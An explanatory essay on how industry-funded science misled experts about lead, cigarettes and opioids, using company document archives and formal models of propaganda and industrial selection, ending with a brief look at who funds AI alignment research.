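In 2007 Purdue's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. The penalties totalled $634.5 million, including $34.5 million from three executives. Annual sales of OxyContin had already passed $1 billion in 2001. After a four-year investigation, prosecutors had recommended felony charges against the executives, but according to ProMarket the Justice Department let them plead guilty to misdemeanours and sealed the record. Doctors therefore learned that Purdue had misled them, but did not see most of the evidence showing how. In 2011 Purdue was planning to win back key opinion leaders whom the case had driven away.

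Many states, cities and counties then sued the industry. Oklahoma won a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the state's Supreme Court overturned it in 2021, ruling that the trial judge had stretched public nuisance law too far. Even so, the lawsuits put the companies' documents into the archives that researchers used in 2024.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty to three federal felonies in November 2020. It admitted that it had defrauded the United States by misrepresenting to the DEA its efforts to prevent diversion of its opioids, and that it had conspired to pay illegal kickbacks, including payments to doctors through its speaker programme. The penalties and civil claims came to about $8.3 billion, most of which the company could never pay.

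The Sackler family, which owned Purdue, offered up to $6 billion towards a settlement in exchange for protection from civil lawsuits over opioids. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the arrangement by five votes to four. It held that bankruptcy law did not allow a court to shield the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, without the consent of the people who might sue them. The dissenting justices warned that the ruling would deprive victims of money that most of them had voted to accept.

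A new settlement, worth up to $7.4 billion, followed in 2025. The Sacklers are to pay up to $6.5 billion of it over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million, and claimants who reject the terms keep the right to sue the family. A bankruptcy judge approved the plan in November 2025. It transfers Purdue's business to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which has a duty to serve the public, and requires the parties to release more than 30 million documents.

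## What company archives and formal models show about how funded science misleads

The Purdue documents will join a collection that began with a leak. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of confidential papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. One set, which included studies of how addictive nicotine is, reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library. According to UCSF Library, the company sued to have the papers removed, but the court ruled that the public had a right to know what they contained.

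In the same year, Minnesota and three other states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant papers from the other, but outsiders do not usually see them. Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, credits Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert "Skip" Humphrey, with breaking precedent by demanding that the files become public. The 1998 settlement required the companies to place millions of documents in two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, and keep them open for ten years. The Master Settlement Agreement with the other states also required companies to post their files online. UCSF started a permanent archive in 2002 with 40 million pages, and *Open doorway to truth* puts the total release at about 70 million.

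ToxicDocs, an archive that opened in January 2018 with 20 million pages, covers lead, asbestos, benzene, silica, polyvinyl chloride and a group of industrial chemicals called PCBs, according to Undark's *In ToxicDocs.org, a Treasure Trove of Industry Secrets*. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who reconstructed Ethyl's dealings with the Bureau of Mines, had collected many of the papers. Their colleague Merlin Chowkwanyun made them searchable.

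The opioid archive, which UCSF runs with Johns Hopkins University, opened in January 2020 with the 503 Oklahoma documents that Gac and colleagues reviewed. By February 2026 it held more than 6.6 million documents, including emails, sales reports, budgets and executives' sworn testimony, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. WTOP News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers* (2026) reports that the two universities will also keep the 30 million documents from Purdue, more than four times as many.

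### Reading the files with hindsight

These archives let historians compare what companies knew with what they said, as with the cigarette chemists' memos. They can also complicate flattering accounts. Irene Campbell, who worked for Robert Kehoe, wrote that his laboratory's staff decided what to publish. *The Polluters* (Howard, 2011), a review of a history of industrial pollution, reports that Kehoe's sponsors had been promised corporate review. Both may be right, since sponsors can have the right to review a paper without the right to stop it, but a reader of Campbell's tribute would not have known to ask about the sponsors' role.

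The files are a poor sample of companies in general, however. They come mostly from firms that were sued, and people rarely sue the makers of harmless products. Chemists at those makers may also have worried about their products for a while, but their memos rarely become public. A reader who already knows that cigarettes kill will notice the memo that predicted it and may overlook ten memos by colleagues who doubted it in good faith.

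Researchers must also choose which documents to read. For *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations*, researchers searched the tobacco files, found nearly 300,000 documents and cut them to about 2,000. They had to discard duplicates and irrelevant papers, but other search terms would have led to a different selection.

The people who collected the papers also had commitments. Columbia Mailman School's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Industrial Toxins* reports that Rosner and Markowitz have testified as expert witnesses for people exposed to toxic substances in more than 30 cases. Rosner argues that companies curate their own archives to look good, whereas ToxicDocs "tells the whole story". He is right about company archives, but ToxicDocs is also selective, because its papers came largely from lawsuits in which the plaintiffs' lawyers decided what to ask for.

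Some evidence was never created. Lawyers advised British American Tobacco not to do research in countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil, where the results might help people suing it. So the archives probably make the average company look more sinister than it is, and understate what the worst ones did.

### Five routes of influence

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works, many based on company files, to describe corporate influence on science across industries. It found eight industries that had repeatedly tried to influence science: tobacco, drugs, chemicals, fossil fuels, mining, food and drink, alcohol, and gambling. It sorted their tactics into five routes, made up of 19 strategies and 64 narrower ones.

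| Route | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Influencing which research gets done and published | Philip Morris ordered a scientist whose rat studies of nicotine addiction were going badly for the company to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never publish |
| Influencing how people interpret the evidence | Industry-funded scientists reanalysed a study linking the metal beryllium to lung cancer, changed some parameters and no longer found a statistically significant link |
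| Spreading favourable messages | Hill & Knowlton, the firm behind the Frank Statement, arranged more than 400 interviews in five months for the chemical industry about dioxin, a by-product of manufacturing |
| Changing how officials may use science | Philip Morris was the driving force behind a US law that lets companies challenge the quality of individual studies that agencies rely on |
| Building trust in the industry | ExxonMobil contributed to a $225 million energy project at Stanford University and then advertised its relationship with the "best minds" |

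All eight industries used at least four of the routes. According to Legg and colleagues, the routes work together to increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of science that favours the industry, and to do the opposite for science that doesn't.

The sugar industry's papers illustrate the first route, and they were found without a lawsuit. In 2010, a Google search led a researcher to 319 documents in a retired chemist's files at the University of Illinois. In the late 1960s, the US government was planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay. Eight of the nine members of its steering committee also sat on a panel the industry had convened on the same subject. The industry then sent the government a report on research priorities. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, 78 per cent of that report went into the government's 1971 call for research proposals, which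 omitted work that could have harmed sugar sales.

Nobody had to falsify anything for this to happen, and an official reading the industry's report would have had no reason to doubt any particular sentence in it. Some of the ideas may have travelled from the government to the industry, since the same experts advised both. The historians could not fully settle whether they did, because they had only one set of industry papers and could not interview those involved.

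Legg and colleagues found all 19 strategies in tobacco, 18 in chemicals and 16 in drugs, but only 10 in gambling. They warn that part of the difference probably reflects how many company files lawsuits have made public. The list also includes things any company might do, such as meeting officials and distributing copies of favourable studies, so it is useful for recognising methods in a case of known deception but much less useful for deciding whether a company is deceiving anyone. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, by Legg, Bryan Clift and Gilmore, applies the list to the foundation that Philip Morris International had funded and recommends further testing of the list.

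A list of tactics cannot show which were necessary. To study this, philosophers have built simplified computer models of scientific communities, in which they can add a propagandist and leave everything else unchanged.

### The propagandist's model

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists compare two options. Suppose a company sells a treatment known to work for 50 patients in 100. A rival treatment works for 60 in 100, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 60 or 40.

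Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the rival treatment is better. Those who think it probably is try it on, say, ten patients, while the others keep using the old treatment and produce no new evidence. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

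Each success is 1.5 times as likely if the rival's true success rate is 60 per cent as if it is 40 per cent, so each success multiplies the odds that the rival is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. In a typical study of ten patients, the rival works for six and fails for four, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). Someone who gave the rival a 25 per cent chance of being better would now give it 43 per cent. A second study with four successes and six failures would return that chance to 25 per cent, and a third with the same result would lower it to 13 per cent.

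Policy makers in the model do no experiments. They start out sceptical of the rival, hear from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by the same rule. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and uses selective sharing, which means sending the policy makers only the results in which the rival worked for fewer than half the patients.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. Counting one point for the rival for each success and one against it for each failure shows roughly who wins. Suppose 20 scientists each test the rival on ten patients. An average study scores 2 points in its favour. By chance, about three of the 20 studies will have fewer than five successes, and together these misleading studies score about 9.4 points against it. A policy maker who hears from four scientists gets about 8 points for the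 rival from them and 9.4 against it from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong answer. One who hears from five scientists gets 10 points for it and drifts slowly towards the right one.

It therefore helps if policy makers consult more scientists, but having more scientists in the field doesn't necessarily help. If 40 scientists were testing the rival and the policy maker still heard from only five, the propagandist would have about twice as many misleading studies to pass on, and would win.

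Larger studies help a lot. If each of the 20 scientists tested 50 patients, an average study would score 10 points for the rival, and all the misleading studies together would score only about 4.7 against it. A policy maker who listened to a single scientist would then usually learn the truth.

The propagandist also does better when the two treatments are nearly equal, because more studies then point the wrong way by chance. This may partly explain why cigarette companies found it easier to keep up an argument about second-hand smoke, where the added risk is small, than about smoking itself.

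A long debate among scientists can improve the science but worsen public understanding of it. Earlier models of this kind suggested that scientists do better if they don't agree too quickly, since a few unlucky results can otherwise lead them all to the wrong theory. But when propaganda is winning, each extra round of debate gives the propagandist more misleading results to send to policy makers.

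### Why many small studies mislead

A company can also pay for its own studies and publish only the ones it likes, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. In their model, the propagandist uses the same honest methods as everyone else, and chooses only how to divide the patients among studies and which results to publish.

A small study is more likely to mislead than a large one. If the rival works 60 per cent of the time, the chance of exactly four successes in ten patients is 210 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶, or 11.1 per cent, where 210 is the number of ways to choose four patients from ten. Adding the chances of three, two, one and no successes gives a 16.6 per cent chance of fewer than five. In a study of 50 patients, the chance of fewer than 25 successes is 5.7 per cent.

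Suppose that the company can afford to test the rival on 1,000 patients.

| How the company divides the patients | Chance that any one study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 patient | 40 per cent | 400 |
| 100 studies of 10 patients | 16.6 per cent | about 17 |
| 20 studies of 50 patients | 5.7 per cent | about 1 |
| 1 study of 1,000 patients | practically zero | none |

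If the company published only the 17 misleading studies of ten patients, doctors would read 17 properly conducted trials in which the rival worked for about 36% of patients, when the real figure is 60%. A reviewer who checked all 17 papers against their raw data would find nothing wrong, and could discover the problem only by learning about the other 83 studies.

In practice nobody would take a study of one patient seriously, and a study of ten would draw suspicion. But scientists still run small studies, because money is limited and universities reward frequent publication. Weatherall and colleagues argue that these studies give propagandists material they don't have to pay for. Sharing other people's misleading results is often more effective than producing their own, they argue, because it costs less and readers cannot dismiss the studies as industry science. Weatherall and colleagues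 suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool their small studies before publishing.

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the cigarette companies used the rule to demand airtime for their science. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result from each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything or chose results at random.

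The model's most questionable assumption is that policy makers take every result at face value and never ask why someone sent them this study and not another. A policy maker who realised that the propagandist passed on only failures would learn very little from one more. Weatherall and colleagues accept that people might adjust for this, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. Real officials also often don't know that a source has an interest, and the cigarette companies hid their lawyers' role in the Japanese study to conceal their own.

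Two other choices in the model help the propagandist. The policy makers start out doubting the better treatment, and they can count the same study twice if they hear of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Preventing this double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policy makers who listened to many scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also tried a journalist who reported only surprising results, but drew no conclusion because the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies. They claim only that propaganda could work this way in the real world, and rely on historians for the evidence that it did.

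### Industrial selection

In this model, scientists usually reach the truth, and only the people who listen to them go wrong. That roughly matches what happened with smoking and lung cancer, but not with opioids, where much of the medical profession came to accept the claim that addiction was rare. Explaining that mistake requires a model in which money can change what the experts themselves believe.

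Weatherall and colleagues give an example from tobacco of how this can begin. The industry's research committee funded Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute scientist who studied asbestos. His work was sound, and he was right that asbestos causes lung cancer. But the companies wanted people to hear about causes other than cigarettes, and they achieved this by funding an honest scientist to continue his existing work.

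Holman and Bruner's main example of industrial selection is the heart drugs that suppressed patients' extra heartbeats but killed patients. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed in 1979 that suppressing these beats might prevent sudden death, but he warned that the drugs could make matters worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, while the researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the extra beats stopped. Measuring extra beats took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

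The drug companies worked with Morganroth and Winkle and asked Morganroth to chair the conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether the drugs prevented deaths. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave any of the three talks on how to measure whether the drugs worked. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts.

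Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. Holman and Bruner point out that he had recommended the same method before he worked with industry, so the money had not changed his mind. The companies had made a researcher who already held a view that suited them more influential. By the mid-1980s researchers without industry funding were also using his measure. One estimate is that tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands, died as a result.

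Holman and Bruner then built a model to check whether this could happen among researchers whom money never influences. In the model, 20 researchers test a drug that is slightly worse than no treatment, and small differences in method make the drug look better to some of them than to others. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, with those who run more trials more likely to be copied.

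Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials, and five of them use methods that favour the drug. A newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of learning a favourable method. If a company pays those five to run 100 extra trials each, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials, and the chance rises to 44 per cent. After the newcomer joins, the next one is even more likely to learn a favourable method.

In the simulations, the more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the right answer, even though no researcher lied or changed their views for money. This effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not then select them by method.

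Differences in method also led the simulated researchers to wrong conclusions when there was no industry money, so a mistaken consensus does not prove that a sponsor was involved. The model also leaves out researchers' ability to discover that their own methods are biased, which real researchers sometimes do. For example, the trial that showed the heart drugs were harmful counted deaths, as Lown's group had done, and many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in it.

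Legg and colleagues think the best solution is to make industries pay into independently administered funds, as Italy, California and Thailand have done with levies on drug, tobacco and alcohol companies. Holman and Bruner's simulations suggest this may not be enough. When they added a public agency that gave money to the most productive researchers, regardless of who had funded their earlier work, the research community did worse than without the agency.

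The example of the 20 researchers shows why. Suppose the agency pays for 500 extra trials and gives them to the five researchers who have run the most, all of whom the company already funds. Those five would then run 1,375 of 2,500 trials, and a newcomer's chance of learning a method that favours the drug would rise from 44 to 55 per cent. If the agency ignored company-funded trials when allocating the money, all 20 researchers would look equally productive and get equal shares, and the chance would fall to 40 per cent.

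In the simulations, an agency that ignored industry-funded work in this way made the community much more reliable. Holman and Bruner admit that scientists might object to an agency that disregards part of their record. Many researchers in the heart-drug case had received money from both the companies and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research.

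## Which features let the reassurance last: the three cases compared

Specialists accepted the reassurance about leaded gasoline for about 40 years, from the federal review of 1926 until Clair Patterson's article of 1965. Doctors believed that opioid addiction was rare for perhaps 25 years from the mid-1980s, although no single event ended that belief. The cigarette companies' reassurance lasted a much shorter time among scientists. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered it proven by 1954 that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies published the Frank Statement in January of that year. Others would date the agreement later. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1957 study group, with members from the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society, which found the case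 established "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Surgeon General's committee agreed in 1964. On any of these dates, the companies delayed scientific agreement by a decade at most, though they delayed regulation and court judgments for much longer.

This difference probably comes from the conditions under which the companies worked. Their tactics cannot explain it, because those were much the same everywhere. Legg and colleagues found the same strategies "time and again" in eight industries, according to the University of Bath's *How corporations influence science, and why they do it* (2021).

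### Nine features in three industries

Nine features of these histories could plausibly have made a reassurance last. Each concerns who could gather evidence, how experts interpreted it, or who could object.

| Feature | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monopoly: only the sponsor or its partners could make the key measurements | Yes, until the 1960s | No | No |
| No rival funder paid for the key research | Yes, until the 1960s | No, public money was available | Public funders existed, but the key trial appeared only in 2018 |
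| Critics bore the burden of proof | Yes, until the 1970s | Yes, in politics and in court | In practice, for long-term use |
| Flawed baseline or wrong study population | Yes: controls who also carried lead, and healthy men | No, for smokers themselves | Yes: hospital patients stood in for people treated at home |
| Experts looked for the most visible form of harm | Yes: recognisable poisoning | Partly: early warnings concerned "excessive" smoking | Yes: addiction that someone had documented |
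| Long delay between exposure and harm | Yes, and the harm was often too subtle to notice | Yes, about 25 years | Shorter |
| The same experts advised officials, led the profession and trained successors | Yes | No | Yes, and companies paid some of them |
| Sponsor reviewed work before publication | Yes in 1924–25; accounts of later years conflict | Yes, in projects that lawyers ran | Yes, for commissioned articles and talks |
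| Dissenters paid a price | Yes | Some evidence | Little evidence |

Many of these entries are simplified. Despite his posts, Robert Kehoe did not control the journals, and he recommended that one of them publish Patterson's work. The entry on "excessive" smoking is based on *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*, a history of the language doctors and officials used to describe the danger. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney testified that excessive cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. A moderate smoker could have found that reassuring, although Burney had not said that moderate smoking was safe.

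### Which features did the work

Cigarettes are a useful contrast because scientists agreed that smoking was harmful even though the companies had plenty of money and several of the nine features in their favour. Those features were therefore not enough to sustain a false belief among experts.

A long delay between exposure and harm protects a product mainly when nobody keeps records in which the harm would eventually appear. According to *This is not a pipe*, the lung cancer epidemic followed the spread of smoking by about 25 years, which could have hidden the connection. But by the early twentieth century doctors in rich countries certified most deaths, so the increase was on record, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains. Lung cancer had already become more common when researchers began asking about the cause, so two German studies, published in 1939 and 1943,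 needed only to ask people with and without the disease how much they had smoked. By contrast, no death certificate recorded that lead had lowered a child's IQ by a few points.

In the lead and opioid cases, unlike the cigarette case, decades passed before anyone independent of the sponsors made the measurement that could have settled the question. With lead, the sponsors' data monopoly meant that almost nobody else could make it. But any large hospital system could have run the kind of year-long opioid trial that finally appeared in 2018, so key evidence can go missing even without a monopoly. The missing measurement probably did more than any other feature to make the reassurance last.

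The next feature, placing the burden of proof on critics, seems to have had little effect alone. It protects a dangerous product when critics have no way to meet that burden. Critics of cigarettes bore it too, but they met it. In 1959 a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians, including Jerome Cornfield and Ernst Wynder, answered the remaining objections to the evidence on smoking. They accepted that there was more to learn, but denied that scientists must suspend judgement until all the evidence is in. That same year, the committee advising the Surgeon General on lead regretted that it had too little medical data, but still approved an increase in the lead allowed in gasoline.

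The wrong study population and the narrow definition of harm probably explain why people were reassured and not merely uninformed. Missing evidence alone would have left doctors uncertain and therefore cautious. But researchers had examined drivers and searched hospital files, so sponsors could point to real data and call it a finding of safety.

The effect of the overlap among experts is harder to judge. Kehoe sat on so many committees partly because he ran the only laboratory with the data, so his influence both resulted from that monopoly and helped maintain it. The opioid specialists had no monopoly, and their influence does seem to have mattered separately, since they based guidelines and courses on a few weak papers.

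Sponsor review and penalties for dissenters rank last. Sponsors reviewed research in all three industries, so sponsor review cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Other authors also misused Hershel Jick's letter without a company needing to edit it. Penalties may deserve a higher rank than the evidence supports, because a young scientist whom they frightened away would have left no record. Patterson and Herbert Needleman both kept working after they were attacked, which is partly why historians know their stories.

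Finally, a rival funder helps only if it funds different questions. In the 1960s the US government had its own institute for dental research, where Robert Stephan had begun work on an animal test of how much decay different foods caused. The sugar industry had known since at least 1950 that sugar damaged teeth, and had looked for ways to control decay without people eating less of it. When the institute launched its national programme in 1971, its priorities were fluoride, bacteria and food additives, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, so public money went largely to the questions the industry preferred.

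### How much three cases can prove

Nine features, each either present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and the table covers only three of those combinations. Almost any ranking of the features could be made to fit so few cases, especially by someone who already knew how each case ended when filling in the table. The features also tend to occur together, so it is difficult to tell which of them mattered.

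The table cannot rule out that the reassurance lasted longer for some products because they were more valuable. Leaded gasoline saved fuel and opioids relieved severe pain, while cigarettes offered nothing comparable. The reassurance lasted longest for the two valuable products, so value fits the pattern as well as the missing measurement does. But a product's value is a reason to accept a known risk, not a reason to believe that the risk is small. If officials had openly relied on value, they would have said that lead harmed some people and was worth it. Instead they said that there was no good evidence of harm. Value may still have made that conclusion more welcome, and it certainly made wrongly restricting a product more harmful, since a doctor who withheld opioids could see the patient suffering.

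Poor instruments explain part of the delay over lead, since most laboratories could not measure the natural level. But the 1926 committee mainly wanted someone to find out whether people's exposure was rising, and a flawed instrument can often detect a rise. If contamination adds 10 units to every sample, for example, an increase in the true level from 15 to 25 still appears as an increase from 25 to 35. Poor instruments explain even less about opioids, because the trial published in 2018 relied largely on patients' own ratings of their pain.

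Honest error is common early in these cases. Researchers first attributed the rise in lung cancer to better diagnosis and to car exhaust, which men were exposed to more than women. Both ideas were sensible, but other researchers tested them and found them inadequate. Honest error therefore explains experts' initial mistakes more easily than it explains why those mistakes persist.

Yet experts can stay wrong for a long time without any company organising it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller describes how doctors agreed for about 30 years, from the mid-1950s, that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent scientist, had published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Accepted physiology held that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and supporters of the bacterial theory had little standing. Drug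 companies had no reason to help them, since antibiotics would cure an ulcer once, while patients had to take acid-reducing drugs indefinitely. To show that bacteria were responsible, Barry Marshall infected himself in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize.

The ulcer case fits the ranking fairly well. No one had a monopoly on the data, but those with money did not pay for the decisive test and those with authority thought it unnecessary. If a profession can hold a false belief for 30 years mostly through inertia, we can't infer from duration alone that the industry caused all 40 years of reassurance about lead.

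A comparison within the lead case may be better evidence than any comparison between industries. Kehoe worked on both the hazard to the men who made and mixed the additive and the hazard to the public, with the same laboratory, sponsor and near-monopoly. He gave good advice on the plants but was badly wrong about the public.

Concentrated tetraethyl lead made workers ill within days or weeks, so a mistake about their safety would have been obvious. It would also have hurt Ethyl, as in 1925, when deaths at the plants stopped its sales. By contrast, the harm that city air did to children was invisible, and families bore the consequences. A sponsor's science may be most reliable where errors show quickly and harm the sponsor, a condition that the nine features do not include.

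### What ended each reassurance

Patterson was an outsider with his own laboratory and did not depend on the lead companies for money. His article persuaded other people to look for the harm he had not been able to show. Nriagu quotes Herbert Stokinger, a former chief of toxicology at the Public Health Service and a close friend of Kehoe's, who regretted that the journal had printed the article. But Stokinger granted that it would start interested groups on "a large and necessary program of investigation".

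Removing lead from gasoline took a change in expert opinion, a new law, a court willing to let regulators act as a precaution, and General Motors' need for unleaded fuel. Another industry's interests can help bring about a change that evidence alone would not, but this depends on luck. If engineers had found a catalytic converter that tolerated lead, General Motors would not have needed unleaded fuel, and the case for removing lead would have rested on health alone.

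Most of the early research that challenged the reassurance about cigarettes was independently funded. The insurance industry also played a small part. Before the Second World War, the biometrician Raymond Pearl studied smoking for it, using the records of some 7,000 Americans. Insurers lose money if they misjudge who will die young, so they have a reason to want the right answer. The court-ordered release of tobacco company documents came 30 years after scientists had agreed that smoking was harmful, and it ended the companies' defence in court.

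Events in the opioid case happened in a worse order. Overdose deaths came first, then prosecutions, then documents, and finally the long clinical trial that doctors had needed before 1996. The deaths drew attention because an overdose kills quickly and a coroner can identify the drug. Waiting for deaths is a terrible way to discover a hazard, and it would not have revealed a harm like lead's at all.

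### Reassurances that held up

The three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they cannot show how often industry reassurance turns out to be wrong. The *Disinformation Playbook*, a guide to corporate deception published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, similarly acknowledges that most companies do not engage in disinformation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that makers call 1,000 products safe and 50 of them are harmful. Some feature, such as a sponsor that pays for most of the research, is present for 45 of the 50 harmful products. If it is also present for 570 of the 950 harmless ones, then 45 of the 615 products with the feature are harmful. That is about 7 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent for all products. If it is present for only 95 of the harmless ones, the figure is 32 per cent. The three cases in the table show only how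 common a feature is among harmful products. How much worry a feature deserves depends just as much on how common it is among harmless ones.

Nobody seems to have counted sponsors' reassurances in this way. The closest attempt counted false alarms instead. Editors of a European Environment Agency report asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner then collected 88 cases that various writers had called regulatory false alarms. They judged that about a third were real risks and that the evidence on another third was unsettled. They judged only four to be false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a corn blight.

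Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that Hansen and Tickner's criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real, for instance by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. He has a point, since the number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers classify doubtful cases, and Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only when they were highly confident that the suspected hazard was harmless. But even a perfect count of the cases where regulators were wrong to act would not show how often companies' reassurances were wrong.

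Some reassurances held up. In the early 1980s, families sued Merrell, claiming that its morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. Merrell had money at stake and paid for a defence. Animal studies had raised concern, but from the mid-1980s studies of women who had taken the drug did not reproduce earlier signs of harm. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a blog post by a lawyer hostile to such lawsuits, adds that for several years about half of all pregnant women took Bendectin, yet the overall rate of birth defects did not change after Merrell withdrew it because of the cost of litigation.

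That is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. If the drug had raised the risk of birth defects by half, the overall rate should have fallen by a fifth once women stopped taking it. If it had raised the risk by 4 per cent, the rate would have fallen by 2 per cent, which could easily go unnoticed. An increase in one rare defect could also go unnoticed.

The results of sponsored research also do not always favour the sponsor. In the review *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, the independent animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs measured larger benefits than the industry-funded ones. Industry-funded authors still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. The industry measurements may be lower because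 companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an inflated result would cost them money. That would match what happened with Kehoe and the plants.

Another review, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, covered 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. However, 32 of 40 industry trials (80 per cent) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of 11 trials with other funding (64 per cent). With only 11 trials in the second group, the review could easily have missed a real difference.

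### When agreement among experts deserves trust

Most people cannot check the evidence on lead or opioids, so they reasonably rely on what experts agree about. Miller argues that agreement deserves extra trust when the best explanation for it is that the experts know something, since shared bias, mistakes or interests can also produce agreement. He cites a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation, in which geneticists concealed serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. The advisers who told Janssen not to discuss the abuse of its fentanyl patch may have reasoned similarly.

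Miller proposes three conditions for judging whether knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several different kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. The people who agree must be socially diverse, including in who pays them. He defends the last condition with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, and population studies and chemical studies all support them. If tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of the research, the evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement.

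The 1964 agreement on smoking met these conditions well. Population studies, animal experiments, pathology and chemistry all supported the same conclusion, and the researchers worked in several countries with different funders. The 1960 agreement on lead failed on diversity, because nearly all the research came from Kehoe's laboratory. It also only appeared to meet the condition on evidence, because his studies of volunteers, workers and villagers used different methods but were all affected by the same contamination.

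Opioids are a harder test because many kinds of institution repeated the same few papers, which made the consensus look diverse. Counting independent data sets would have worked better than counting institutions. Diversity of funding is also hard to check when experts don't disclose who pays them, and some opioid specialists didn't.

Shwed and Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* tries to detect consensus from how papers cite one another, without relying on anyone's judgement. The method treats a field as settled when its internal divisions fade, and it classes as settled the findings that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. Their *Symmetry Is Beautiful* adds that smoking research in the 1950s kept returning to old questions, as one would expect if someone was paying to keep them open. But the method detects whether scientists are still arguing,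 so a literature in which most authors cite the same letter for the same mistaken claim would presumably look settled too.

A correct consensus can also fail Miller's conditions. In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller applies them to Bendectin and concludes that judges should not have deferred to the agreement that the drug was safe. Experts had disagreed about whether studies of women should outweigh animal and laboratory studies, and the courts had helped to settle that question before relying on the answer. Schachtman Law's *Diclegis and Vacuous Philosophy of Science* harshly criticizes this analysis. But Miller does not claim that Bendectin was dangerous. He argues that when a consensus fails the conditions, the agreement adds nothing to the underlying evidence, so a judge has to examine that evidence directly. Judges could do this for Bendectin, but the studies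 they would have needed for lead in 1960 and opioids in 1996 did not exist.

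## Who employs, pays and publishes AI alignment researchers

One of Boaz Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus is that the experts who agree do not all depend on the same kind of funder. Lead research did not meet this condition in 1960, because one industry paid for nearly all of it. Alignment research has more funders, but the companies that build AI systems employ many of its best-known researchers and do not publish how many.

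### How the field moved into the companies

In the 2000s alignment was mainly a concern of small charities and university institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. Some people who shared the concern later started companies. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they objected to Google's purchase of DeepMind, another AI developer. Dario Amodei left OpenAI, which he thought had become too commercial, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024).

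In the lead industry, Charles Kettering hired Robert Kehoe after tetraethyl lead had started killing workers. In AI, by contrast, people worried about the dangers before there was a product, and some of them went on to sell it.

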